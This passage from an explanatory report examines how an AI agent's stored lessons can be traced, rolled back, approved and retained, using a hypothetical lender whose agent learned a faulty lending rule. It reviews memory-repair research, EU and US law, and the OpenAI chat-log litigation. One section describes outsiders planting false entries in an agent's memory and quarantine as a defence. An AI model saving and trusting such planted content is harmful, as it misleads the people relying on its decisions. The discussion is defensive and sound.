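| Provenance preservation | A rewritten entry keeps enough of its history for someone to check and revise it | If the agent merges L into a broader lesson, the link to the 20 loans survives |
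| Deletion propagation | Deleting an entry also reaches its summaries, search indexes and derived entries | Deleting L reaches any lesson built on it |
| Rollback traceability | Every action links back to the entries that justified it | D-11204 lists L |

Rollback traceability is what makes the 900 decisions findable.

Ding and colleagues also ran a small pilot evaluation of seven systems. They used nine patterns of events, such as a deletion request, a withdrawn permission or an outside action that needed rollback, and checked whether each system met 15 obligations.

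| System | Obligations met (of 15) |
|---|---|
| Reference program that applies the rules directly | 15 |
| Three stores of raw text | 7 each |
| Store of extracted facts, built for the test | 4 |
| Mem0, a memory package that extracts facts | 3 |
| No memory | 0 |

Of the three text stores, one gave the model the most recent entries, one the most similar entries, and one everything. All three met the same obligations, so better retrieval would not have helped. A model can read in the text that a user deleted a value, but these stores had no field for the current permission or for a log of rollbacks. The systems that extracted facts did worse because extraction discarded some of the structure in the raw text.

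The reference program has the scoring rules built into it, so its score of 15 shows only that a system can meet them all. The other systems used small models. The pilot did not test whether adding the missing fields to an ordinary store would close the gap in scores, nor did it measure how well any system recovers from a fault.

### How well recovery works

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) have since measured recovery directly in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*. They put faulty entries into 150 shopping, travel and customer-support cases, and each case then ended in a wrong answer. They identified the faulty entries for every method and required it to produce the right answer. They then repeated the last request with the repaired store to see whether the failure came back.

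| Method | Cases recovered (%) | Recovered cases that failed again (%) | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all retrieved entries | 34.0 | 43.1 | 4.1 |
| Erase the whole memory | 40.7 | 19.7 | 4.0 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3 | 12.1 | 9.8 |
| Trace the effects and redo selected steps | 85.3 | 26.6 | 5.7 |
| Trace the effects and redo nearly every step | 84.0 | 7.1 | 24.0 |

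Deleting entries therefore worked poorly once the agent had used them. Tracing their effects worked much better, but the store could still contain errors even when the agent's new answer was correct. Redoing nearly every step made repeat failures much rarer but took about four times as many model calls. That is more practical for the lender with 900 decisions than with 12,000.

These results come from GPT-4o, an old model, and from faults that the researchers had already located. The tracing method keeps a step if any unaffected source supports even part of it. This rule could leave D-11204 in place because the agent had also read a credit report, although the report alone might not have justified a refusal.

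Many existing memory systems do not attempt this kind of repair. Zhao, Dai and colleagues tested six, including Mem0, and found that 69.8 to 94.3 per cent of affected entries stayed in use after someone deleted or corrected their source. Their method reduced this to zero, but only because it first withdraws every affected entry and the test gave it complete links. Of the withdrawn entries that it might have repaired, between 5 and 45 per cent returned to use, depending on the test. Thorough rollback can therefore leave an agent without much of what it had learned from the faulty source.

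Commercial tools can restore an earlier version of an entry. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* says that every change creates an immutable version, which developers can use for recovery. However, the website i-SCOOP reports that Anthropic keeps older versions for only 30 days, so a lender that finds a fault after six months may need its own copies. Restoring the text of a lesson does not correct the decisions the agent made with it.

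The agent could instead store fewer conclusions and read the original records each time. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) compared the two approaches on medication lists after a hospital record was withdrawn or replaced. Repairing only the affected entries took a fifth to a tenth of the tokens (units of text) needed to rebuild the memory. But with short records, every memory design used at least twice as many tokens overall as rereading. The 20 loan outcomes behind L are also short. An agent that reread them would see any corrections, but it could still draw the same bad conclusion from 3 defaults.

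### False entries from outsiders

L was an honest mistake, but an outsider might also try to plant a false entry in the store. Anthropic warns that an agent handling untrusted text, such as web pages or users' messages, could save malicious content and trust it in later sessions.

The agent is unlikely to catch such an entry later. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) tested agents by altering facts in their memory partway through tasks. The agent often noticed the change while the original evidence was still in its context, but never recovered once that context was gone. A new session at the lender starts without the earlier context, so the store has to record where each entry came from.

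Microsoft's security guidance recommends labelling every entry with its source, the identity behind it, the time and the model version. It also recommends logging both reads and writes, and tracking where an entry has spread. If the lender traced a false entry to an applicant's document, it could then find every other entry that came from it.

New entries from untrusted sources should go into quarantine, where reviewers can read them but the agent cannot retrieve them. Quarantine works best before the agent first uses an entry. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that one such design prevents further retrieval but does not repair what the agent has already derived from the entry.

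### Testing lessons before they take effect

The lender could put its own agent's lessons through quarantine too, and release each one only after a test on past cases and a person's approval. Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, tested the value of such a check. A model proposes a change to a small library of lessons, and the system reruns up to 36 past tasks, half of which had failed and half of which had passed. It accepts the change only if:

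```
(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0   and   R ≤ R₀
```

F is the number of previously failed tasks that now pass, and R is the number of previously passed tasks that now fail. F₀ and R₀ are the same counts without the change. The change must fix more tasks than it breaks and must not increase the number of broken tasks.

This method raised the success rate of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, from 40.6 to 88.8 per cent on tasks with electronic health records. Writing lessons without the check did no better than using no lessons. The check required about 3.7 times as many model calls during training as the simplest memory methods, and the method did not help in environments with open-ended actions.

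The rule does not transfer directly to lending. Suppose the lender tested L on the 20 loans it was based on, and F₀ and R₀ were zero. L would have prevented 3 defaults and refused 17 people who did not default, so it would score 3 − 17 = −14 on the first condition and fail. But the lender's cut-off of 10 per cent implies that one default costs as much as nine good loans earn. With that weighting, L would score 3 × 9 − 17 = 10 and pass. It would still fail the second condition, as would any lending rule that turned away even one good borrower.

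Testing L on the loans that produced it is also circular. Moll and colleagues avoid this by testing on tasks outside the batch that prompted the change, but the lender may have had no other short-tenure loans with known outcomes. A trial on old applications would show only how many people L would refuse, so someone would still have to decide whether 20 loans were enough evidence to justify refusing them.

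The choice of test cases also matters. *ESCROW* (2026), which describes a similar check for business agents, acknowledges that protection is certain only for the cases tested. A test set without short-tenure applicants would show no harm from L. *FINSKILLOPS* (2026), a system that answers questions about company filings, also tests whether a lesson activates on cases it should not cover. To test this, the lender could include applicants with seven or eight months in their job.

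### Approval and its costs

Not every lesson needs a person's approval. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a memory service, Zep, that can approve some kinds of lesson automatically and send others to a person for review. The reviewer sees related changes together and must accept or reject them as a group, so she cannot approve a lesson while overlooking a conflicting one. The lender could require a person's approval only for lessons that can lead to refusals.

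Approval slows learning, but the delay would have done little harm in L's case. L caused about nine wrongful refusals a week. If L had been right, with a true default rate of 15 per cent, those nine loans would have led to about 1.4 defaults, compared with the 0.9 allowed under the lender's policy. Waiting a week would therefore have led to about half an extra default. Approval might not be worth the delay for a fraud rule, because criminals may exploit the delay within hours.

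A greater danger is that approval becomes routine. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) points out that a low correction rate can mean either that an agent is competent or that its reviewer has stopped checking carefully. If the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, a signature under L would make the rule look better supported without adding evidence. The reviewer should therefore have to write down why the evidence is sufficient.

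An expiry date limits the damage from a faulty lesson that a reviewer misses. In January, GitHub (2026) announced that its coding agent's memories would expire after 28 days. GitHub's documentation now says that the limit applies to unused entries, and that the timer may reset when the agent successfully checks an entry and uses it. This rule suits facts about code, which the agent can check against the current code. If use alone reset the timer, the rule would not have removed L, because the agent retrieved L about five times a day.

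L would have needed a fixed expiry date. If it had expired after 28 days, on 1 March, it would have caused about 37 wrongful refusals instead of 240. The agent could then have lent to short-tenure applicants again, producing the evidence that L had prevented it from gathering. But none of those loans could have been 90 days overdue before the end of May. Until then, the lender would have had to reject any renewal based on the same 20 loans. Otherwise, L would have been back in force before any new outcomes arrived.

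## What the law requires to be recorded, kept and disclosed

To undo lesson L, the hypothetical lender needs the entry for L, a log of every retrieval and the outcomes of 20 loans. Whether the law requires it to keep all of these depends on where it operates and when the rules take effect.

### When the EU's rules apply

The main record-keeping duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

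The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the law firm Cooley, the original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, and the Annex III rules were delayed mainly because technical standards were not ready. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the amended articles.

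Older systems get a further exemption. Under Article 111, the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system that was in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. The lender's agent was already screening loans in 2026, so the rules might never apply to it. Under Recital 177 of the original Act, a "significant change" is equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", the Act's term for a change that requires a new assessment. L was stored too early to trigger the rules, but a similar lesson stored in January 2028 might bring the whole agent under them.

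If the rules had applied in February 2026 and the lender had been in the EU, its duties would have depended on its role. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system. A lender is both if it built its own agent or, under Article 25, if it turned a general-purpose assistant into a loan screener.

### What the system must log

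Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists three purposes for the log: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, supporting the provider's monitoring after release, and letting the deployer monitor the system in use.

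The article lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the result. The article has no such list for credit, so a lender could record the time, application number and decision for D-11204, leave out the "retrieved" field, and argue that it had logged the event.

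I think that argument is weak. One purpose of logging under Article 12 is to help identify risks, and a log that omitted L could not help anyone identify the risk L created. The same reasoning supports logging the moment L took effect on 1 February. But the article mentions neither stored lessons nor retrieval, so the lender would be relying on an interpretation.

### Six months, and who can ask

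Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs they control, and Article 26(6) gives deployers the same duty. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the documents those rules require, and so may have to keep them longer.

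Six months would have been too short for L. A lender that deleted each log entry on the first permitted day could have deleted the 1 February entry, which showed when L took effect, on 1 August, just before the complaint. It would still have had D-11204, which it had to keep until 14 January 2027. The lender could hardly call six months suitable for loans that take years to repay, but the Act doesn't specify a longer period for credit.

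Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years. An authority investigating in 2035 might therefore be able to read how the provider intended the agent to learn, but not what the agent learned.

The words "under their control" also exclude the best independent evidence about L, the model provider's copy of what the agent read. A company that supplies only the general-purpose model is not the provider of the loan-screening system, so Article 19 does not require it to keep that copy. But Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the system's provider needs. The lender could use that agreement to have the copies kept longer.

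Several bodies could demand the lender's records:

- The competent authority can obtain logs from the provider by giving reasons for its request. For a regulated lender, this is normally the financial supervisor.
- A market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, has full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data. It can see source code only if that is necessary and other checks have failed or proved insufficient.
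- Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body, can get documents through the market surveillance authority.

The authority's power over training data may not cover the 20 loans behind L. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and although the agent learned from the loans, L changed no parameters. The authority's wider powers to demand documents might cover the loans, but the Act's rules on the quality of training data would not clearly apply to them.

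The July amendments also gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the power to order companies to retain data. That would be useful in a dispute like *Benavides v. Tesla*. But the power covers only systems the Office supervises, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying model and those in very large online platforms. Financial supervisors remain responsible for systems provided by regulated financial institutions.

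### Preserving evidence after a serious incident

Under the Act, a serious incident includes a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. L might qualify if it unlawfully discriminated, for example by excluding many women who had just returned to work. The provider would then have to report the incident to the authority within 15 days of learning of it.

Article 73 also requires the provider to tell the authority before investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This could conflict with the advice to suspend L at once. The lender can follow both by copying the store, the settings and the logs, telling the authority, and suspending L the same day.

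### The duty to collect outcomes

Article 72 comes closest to requiring outcome records. It obliges providers to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on how a system performs throughout its lifetime. The data can come from deployers or other sources, so O-0131 would fit, since it came from the loan-servicing system. Article 12 covers such a record less naturally, because a default happens outside the agent and months after its session.

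Each provider needs a written monitoring plan. The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template, but the amended Act instead provides for guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Financial institutions may include the required elements in their existing monitoring plans.

The article does not define an adequate outcome for a loan or specify how long to wait for one. Since refused applicants have no loan outcomes, the plan should also cover refusals by group and the results of any random approvals.

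Another duty on deployers of credit-scoring systems could expose a lesson like L. Article 27 requires them to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use, including which groups it is likely to affect, and to send the results to the authority. They must update the assessment if they consider that one of its elements has changed. L created a newly affected group, but the duty to update depends on the deployer noticing the change, and nobody at the lender had read L.

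### Systems that keep learning

Some systems covered by the Act go on learning after release. Article 15 requires their developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures to mitigate these "feedback loops". The lender's store has such a loop, because the agent can retrieve old refusals as examples for new ones. But the article does not specify what record would show that the developer had controlled the loop.

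Before a high-risk system goes into service, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification calls for a new one. Simplified from Article 3(23), the test is:

```
substantial modification =
    a change to the system after it went into service
    AND the provider did not foresee or plan it
        in the first conformity assessment
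    AND (it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements
         OR it changes the purpose the provider assessed)
```

Article 43(4) makes an exception for learning. If the provider fixed a change to the system and its performance in advance, and described it in the technical documentation, the change is not a substantial modification. The provider of the lender's agent might have used this (invented) plan:

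```
allowed:     lessons about which documents to request
conditional: lessons that can lead to refusals, if
             - the 95 per cent interval for the group's default
               rate lies entirely above 10 per cent, and
             - a credit officer approves the lesson
test:        200 old applications rerun with and without the lesson
otherwise:   keep the lesson out of use and reassess the system
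```

L would have failed, because its interval starts at about 3 per cent and nobody approved it.

A vaguer plan, such as documentation stating only that "the agent learns from experience", would be harder to judge. The provider would have foreseen that the agent would learn lessons, but not that one of them would exclude nearly everyone new to a job. Article 43(4) refers to changes in the system "and its performance", which suggests that the plan must limit the effects of learning as well as mention it. It is unclear how tight those limits must be.

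### Whether L is a substantial modification

The lender would have arguments on both sides of each part of the test.

| Part of the test | Why L might meet it | Why L might not |
|---|---|---|
| A change to the system | The agent's treatment of a whole group changed | The model, prompt and software stayed the same |
| Unplanned | Nobody described this rule in the first assessment | The documentation may have said that the agent writes lessons |
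| Affects compliance | L fed a loop of refusals that nobody controlled | The lender may have no measurements showing that accuracy fell |
| Changes the purpose | No good argument | The agent still screened loan applications |

The first part is the hardest. The Act defines input data as data that a system receives or acquires and on which it bases an output. L fits this definition because the harness put it in the context next to the application. If L was only input, the system never changed. But the Act's definition of an AI system allows for adaptiveness after deployment, and Recital 128 describes learning as a system automatically adapting how it carries out its functions. Storing L changed how the system carried out its functions, even though no parameter changed.

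I think the second reading is better, because the first would let a provider avoid reassessment by moving its rules out of the prompt and into a store. On the second reading, L would probably be a substantial modification if the documentation did not limit what lessons could do, because L created an uncontrolled feedback loop. This is my judgement, and the text is untested. Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, and they would be more useful if they covered changes to an agent's memory.

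It is also unclear who would have modified the system. Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. If the lender had bought its agent from a vendor, the lender could argue that the vendor's software wrote L, and the vendor could argue that L came from the lender's loans. A contract can assign the compliance work to one of them but might not determine which is legally the provider.

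The provider of a credit-scoring system assesses it without an independent body, so the lender could carry out a new assessment of L itself and find no problems. It would still have to record its reasons in a document that the authority could later demand, which it did not do on 1 February.

### Standards for the log

The draft European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, may supply some of the missing detail. It builds on ISO/IEC 24970, which it cites as an undated final draft. According to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, prEN 18229-1 went to national standards bodies on 28 May 2026 for comment, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027.

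If publication stays on schedule, companies will have about six months with the European standard before the Annex III rules apply. The standard is also not yet harmonised, so a company that follows the draft is not presumed to meet the requirements it covers. That presumption applies only once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal.

The draft is more helpful for L than Article 12. It has separate headings for events that may indicate a substantial modification and for continually reassessing which events to log. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, so if the lender's rules required a credit officer to approve L, the missing approval could be an event to log.

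If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. If an applicant lost a flat because of L, that would be a good reason to keep the February entries for longer than six months.

Its definition of traceability is narrower. For the purposes of Article 12, the logs should let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The lender's agent could pass this check if it were done carelessly, because "model build 7, screening prompt 3" was correct on 14 July. The check would reveal L only if the version also identified the contents of the store. CEN also uses "integrity" to mean both accuracy and completeness, so a hash chain alone would not establish it.

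### What the applicant can demand

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask about the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but she does not get the log. She can also complain to the market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its work but need not reverse the decision.

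This right applies only where EU law does not already provide one, and EU law often does for fully automated decisions. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The applicant could rely on that article in August 2026, regardless of the AI Act's start date, because nobody at the lender took part in decision D-11204.

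The EU's Court of Justice explained what that information must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22, on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian courts held that Dun & Bradstreet owed her an explanation, but she and the authorities disagreed over whether it had given her enough of one.

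The Court held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not readily understand either. The explanation had to let her challenge the decision. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

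The agent's stated reason for D-11204 would be a poor answer because it leaves out L, the principle the agent actually applied. In a better letter, the lender would tell the applicant that she had been in her job for four months and that the agent had a rule against applicants with less than six. The lender would also tell her how often the agent approved her application when it was rerun with, say, seven months. The lender would have to run that test first, because its earlier replays never changed her time in the job.

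Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing rights. National law cannot create a blanket exemption from disclosure for trade secrets. The lender could not withhold L from the authority by calling its lending rules confidential.

The judgment helps the applicant find out that L led to the refusal. It is less clear whether she could demand the evidence for L. Arguably, "3 defaults in 20 loans" is part of the logic, since she cannot effectively contest the rule without it. But the Court focused on how the company used her own data, and the 20 loans belonged to other people. The lender could still disclose the totals without revealing anything about any individual borrower.

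### Credit, hiring and medical rules in the United States

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applies to lenders whether or not they use AI. A lender must generally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Those reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered.

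The regulation's model form lists "length of employment" as a reason. A US lender that uses this phrase could probably comply without mentioning L. The applicant would learn which factor counted against her, but not that the threshold was six months or that an agent had set it overnight.

Regulation B requires the lender to keep the application, the notice and other recorded information used in the evaluation for 25 months after the notice. L is recorded information that the agent used, so the lender should keep the version the agent read. Older official commentary allows a lender to keep only the items entered from the application if its computer decides from those items alone. That exception would not fit D-11204, because L did not come from the application. Applicants have up to five years to sue, so even a lender that follows the rule may have deleted the file before an applicant sues.

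California has the broadest retention rule of those compared here, though it covers only employment. Under regulations in force since 1 October 2025, employers must keep data from automated decision systems for four years, including inputs, outputs and the data used to develop or customise a system for that employer. If a hiring agent had inferred a rule like L from 20 past employees, the regulations would probably cover both the rule and the records behind it.

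US rules on medical devices are the closest parallel to the EU's exception for planned learning. A manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Changes within the plan need no new application. Unlike in EU credit scoring, a regulator reviews the plan before anyone relies on it.

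| Regime | What the company must record or keep | For how long | Who may demand it | Record of 14 July 2026 kept at least until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, once in force | Automatic logs of events | A suitable period, at least six months | Competent authorities; affected people get only an explanation | 14 January 2027 |
| US Regulation B | Application, notice and information used to decide | 25 months after the notice | Enforcement agencies, and courts in a lawsuit; applicants get only the reasons | 14 August 2028, if the notice went out the same day |
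| California employment rules | Applications, personnel records and automated-decision data | Four years from the record or the decision, whichever is later | The Civil Rights Department, and courts in a lawsuit | 14 July 2030 |
| FDA rules for devices | Design, testing and change records | The device's lifetime, at least two years from release | FDA inspectors | Depends on the device |

Colorado's 2024 AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, took a similar approach to learning. It required a new impact assessment within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification, but exempted changes from learning that the company had determined in advance and documented. Companies had to keep their assessments for at least three years after the system's final deployment. Legislators failed to agree on a rewrite in 2025 and postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026. Its contents have been in dispute since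 it passed, so a company should check the version now in force before relying on these details.

### Which duties reach lessons and outcomes

| Duty | Decisions | Lessons | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 logs | Yes | Probably, as events that change the system | Not clearly |
| AI Act, Article 72 monitoring | As performance data | Only through their effects | Yes, where an outcome exists |
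| AI Act, Article 43(4) reassessment | No | Yes, if a lesson substantially modifies the system | No |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) explanation | Yes | Yes, if the agent applied the lesson to the person | No |
| Regulation B records | Yes | Probably, if the agent used the lesson | Not for their own sake |
| California employment records | Yes | Probably | Probably, if they helped to shape the system |

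The law is clearest about records of decisions. It mostly covers lessons indirectly, through duties to explain what changed the system or why it refused someone. Outcomes fall mainly under monitoring rules.

None of these rules expressly requires a lesson to list the outcomes it was derived from, but the lender should keep the "derived from" line in L's entry anyway.

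## How long to keep records and when to delete them

Keeping the "derived from" line in lesson L's entry means keeping records of the 20 borrowers behind it, who gave the invented lender their details to get a loan. Applicants whom the agent later declined may need those records for years. An applicant declined in July 2026 might first hear of L in 2029, when another applicant's lawsuit reaches the news. If the lender has deleted its files by then, neither she nor the lender can show whether L affected her.

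Each extra year of storage also exposes more people to leaks, curious employees and demands from outsiders. The agent makes about 24,000 decisions a year. If the lender deletes each record after six months, it holds about 12,000 at any time. If it keeps each record for six years, it will eventually hold about 144,000, and one break-in could expose twelve times as many.

### What the GDPR allows

The GDPR sets no fixed retention period. Under Article 5(1)(e), the storage limitation rule, a company may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require. Under Article 5(1)(b), the purpose limitation rule, it must specify those purposes when it collects the data and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with them. The lender therefore needs a reason for each retention period, and Article 13 requires it to tell applicants either the period or the criteria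 for setting it.

The lender keeps entry D-11204 for several purposes, which end at different times. It first used the applicant's details to decide her application, which took one morning. It then let the agent retrieve the entry as an example for later cases. It also needs the entry to answer her complaint and to check how the agent treats people who are new to their jobs.

Using D-11204 as an example for the agent is the hardest of these uses to justify. Article 6(4) lists factors for judging whether a new use is compatible with the original one, including the link between the two and the consequences for the person. Learning from loans that people repaid or defaulted on is closely linked to lending. But a refused application has no repayment outcome, so the agent can learn from it only how it decided before. The lender could remove refused applications from the agent's store within weeks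 and lose almost nothing. Removing them would also stop the agent from copying refusals like D-10877. Privacy therefore conflicts much less with good learning here than it does with keeping evidence.

A retention period that is normal in the industry may still be too long. In *SCHUFA Holding* (joined cases C-26/22 and C-64/22), a German credit agency had copied data from the public insolvency register about people whom a court had released from their debts. The register deleted the data after six months, but the agency kept it for three years under an industry code of conduct. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that the agency could not keep the data longer than the register did.

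### When someone asks for erasure

Article 17 lets people demand that a company erase their data, for example when the company no longer needs it or has used it unlawfully. The company normally has a month to respond. The two exceptions that matter most for learning records let a company keep data if EU or national law requires it to, or if it needs the data to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. Both exceptions cover only the data that is necessary, so the mere possibility of a lawsuit would not justify keeping everything forever.

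Suppose the applicant behind D-10877 asks for erasure in September. The agent read D-10877 before it made D-11204, so the entry is evidence in another person's complaint. Article 17's exception for legal claims is not limited to claims by the person requesting erasure, so the lender can probably keep a copy for that complaint. The lender should still remove the entry from the agent's store, because the agent doesn't need it for a legal claim.

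Article 18 describes a middle course, restriction, where a company stores data but uses it only for narrow purposes, such as legal claims or protecting another person's rights. An applicant can also use this article to prevent deletion. If the lender planned to erase D-11204 but she needed it for a claim, she could require the lender to keep it.

### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles, and other publishers followed. Logs of users' conversations with ChatGPT became evidence because they could show how often it reproduced those articles, though people who used ChatGPT in 2023 had no reason to expect that newspapers' lawyers would want their conversations.

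In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused the publishers' request that OpenAI preserve everything. She asked whether it could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI pointed to users' wishes and to privacy laws around the world. By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would keep those chats without an order, and the publishers had suggested that it was deleting a significant number. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it.

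The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member-state law, so a New York court order would not by itself meet it. The exception for legal claims has no such limit, but to use it OpenAI would have had to argue that keeping every European user's deleted chats was necessary for an American copyright case.

The parties later agreed to narrow the order. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty on 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of website domains, many of them news sites, wherever the requests came from. OpenAI wrote in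 an October update to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that the publishers still wanted it to keep a set of user data from April to September 2025.

A second dispute concerned how much OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million as a first step. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), OpenAI drew these at random from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business and API customers, who connect their own software to its models. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and produce only the conversations involving the publishers. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected the proposal and that the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her orders. According to MLex's *OpenAI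 must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026), Stein found on 5 January 2026 that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs.

OpenAI had delivered the sample in December with more than 19 billion redactions, an average of about 950 per conversation, according to News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves in court. Wang told OpenAI at a January hearing that the redactions had made the data "unusable", and a week later the company produced a version with fewer redactions. On 9 March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

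In July, the publishers (the News Plaintiffs) asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly destroying and hiding evidence. They allege that it deleted billions of consumer chats and nearly all its API logs after the lawsuit began, and kept deleting after the May 2025 order. They want the judge to find that the logs would have shown ChatGPT reproducing their work substantially and systematically. *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (MLex, 2026) summarises the company's August reply, which called the request an attempt to avoid having to prove the case. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November that the parties were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide claims without a trial.

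### A reason to keep less

In June 2025, OpenAI was under a court order to keep deleted chats, even though users could reasonably have expected them to be gone soon. The order also covered API content, although the later 20-million sample did not. If a lender used OpenAI's API that summer, OpenAI could have had to keep applicants' financial information because of a dispute about newspaper articles. The programmer Simon Willison thought at the time that paying customers might move to providers whose retention promises no court had overridden.

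The simplest protection against such demands is to have nothing to hand over. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer, who argues that a company that cared about privacy would not have collected all this data. A firm's lawyers may give the same advice to protect the firm rather than people's privacy, since a deleted lesson cannot be used against it in court.

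Timing limits how far a firm can use deletion this way. The publishers argue that OpenAI had to suspend routine deletion once they sued. If the court accepts their request, it will treat the missing logs as supporting the publishers. The lender would run a similar risk if it deleted D-11204 after the applicant complained. Deletion can also hurt an innocent firm. Without its retrieval log, the lender could not show that L affected only 900 of the 12,000 decisions.

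To prepare for both problems, the law firm Duane Morris advises companies to build controls that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products, and to track preservation costs so that they can argue for a narrower order (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025, *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*). The lender should also be able to pause deletion by lesson. It could then keep the records of the 900 decisions that retrieved L while continuing to delete the others on schedule.

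What the lender stores matters as much as how long it keeps it. Conversations are useful in disputes nobody foresaw because they contain whatever people chose to type. A record that lists an application number, the entries retrieved and the decision is very useful to the applicant, though a newspaper would have little use for it.

### Separate stores for working and for evidence

The easiest way to set different retention periods for different purposes is to keep two stores. The agent reads the working store, and the lender can delete from it freely. The evidence store holds the audit trail, which the agent never reads. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a guide on a security blog, recommends letting the harness add to this store but not read, change or delete anything in it, and giving reviewers a separate login.

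Separating the stores doesn't reduce the amount of personal data in the evidence store, and one applicant's file can contain another's details. To show what the agent read on 14 July, the harness saves the full text it sent to the model. That text includes D-10877, so if the lender erases D-10877 everywhere, it can no longer replay D-11204 exactly.

A record can also become practically useless without being deleted. The news publishers suing OpenAI allege that it made tens of billions of chats unsearchable by compressing them. OpenAI told the court that searching a large set of logs for specific content would require a costly new system, but the publishers dispute this. The lender should occasionally try to find and open an old record before it relies on the archive.

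### Pseudonyms and encryption keys

The lender can pseudonymise the log by replacing each applicant's name with a random number and storing the table that links names to numbers separately. This makes a stolen copy of the log less harmful, but the GDPR still treats the entries as personal data in the lender's hands because the lender can reverse the replacement. Someone who knows the applicant may also recognise her from her employer, income and start date. Removing those details protects her better but can destroy the evidence, as OpenAI's 19 billion redactions did. A reviewer cannot check whether L applied to her if the lender has removed her time in the job.

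Encryption lets the lender delay that choice. It encrypts each applicant's details with a key used only for her, and when the period ends, it destroys the key instead of the entry. After that, an (invented) decision record might look like this:

```
id:           D-11204
time:         2026-07-14 10:42
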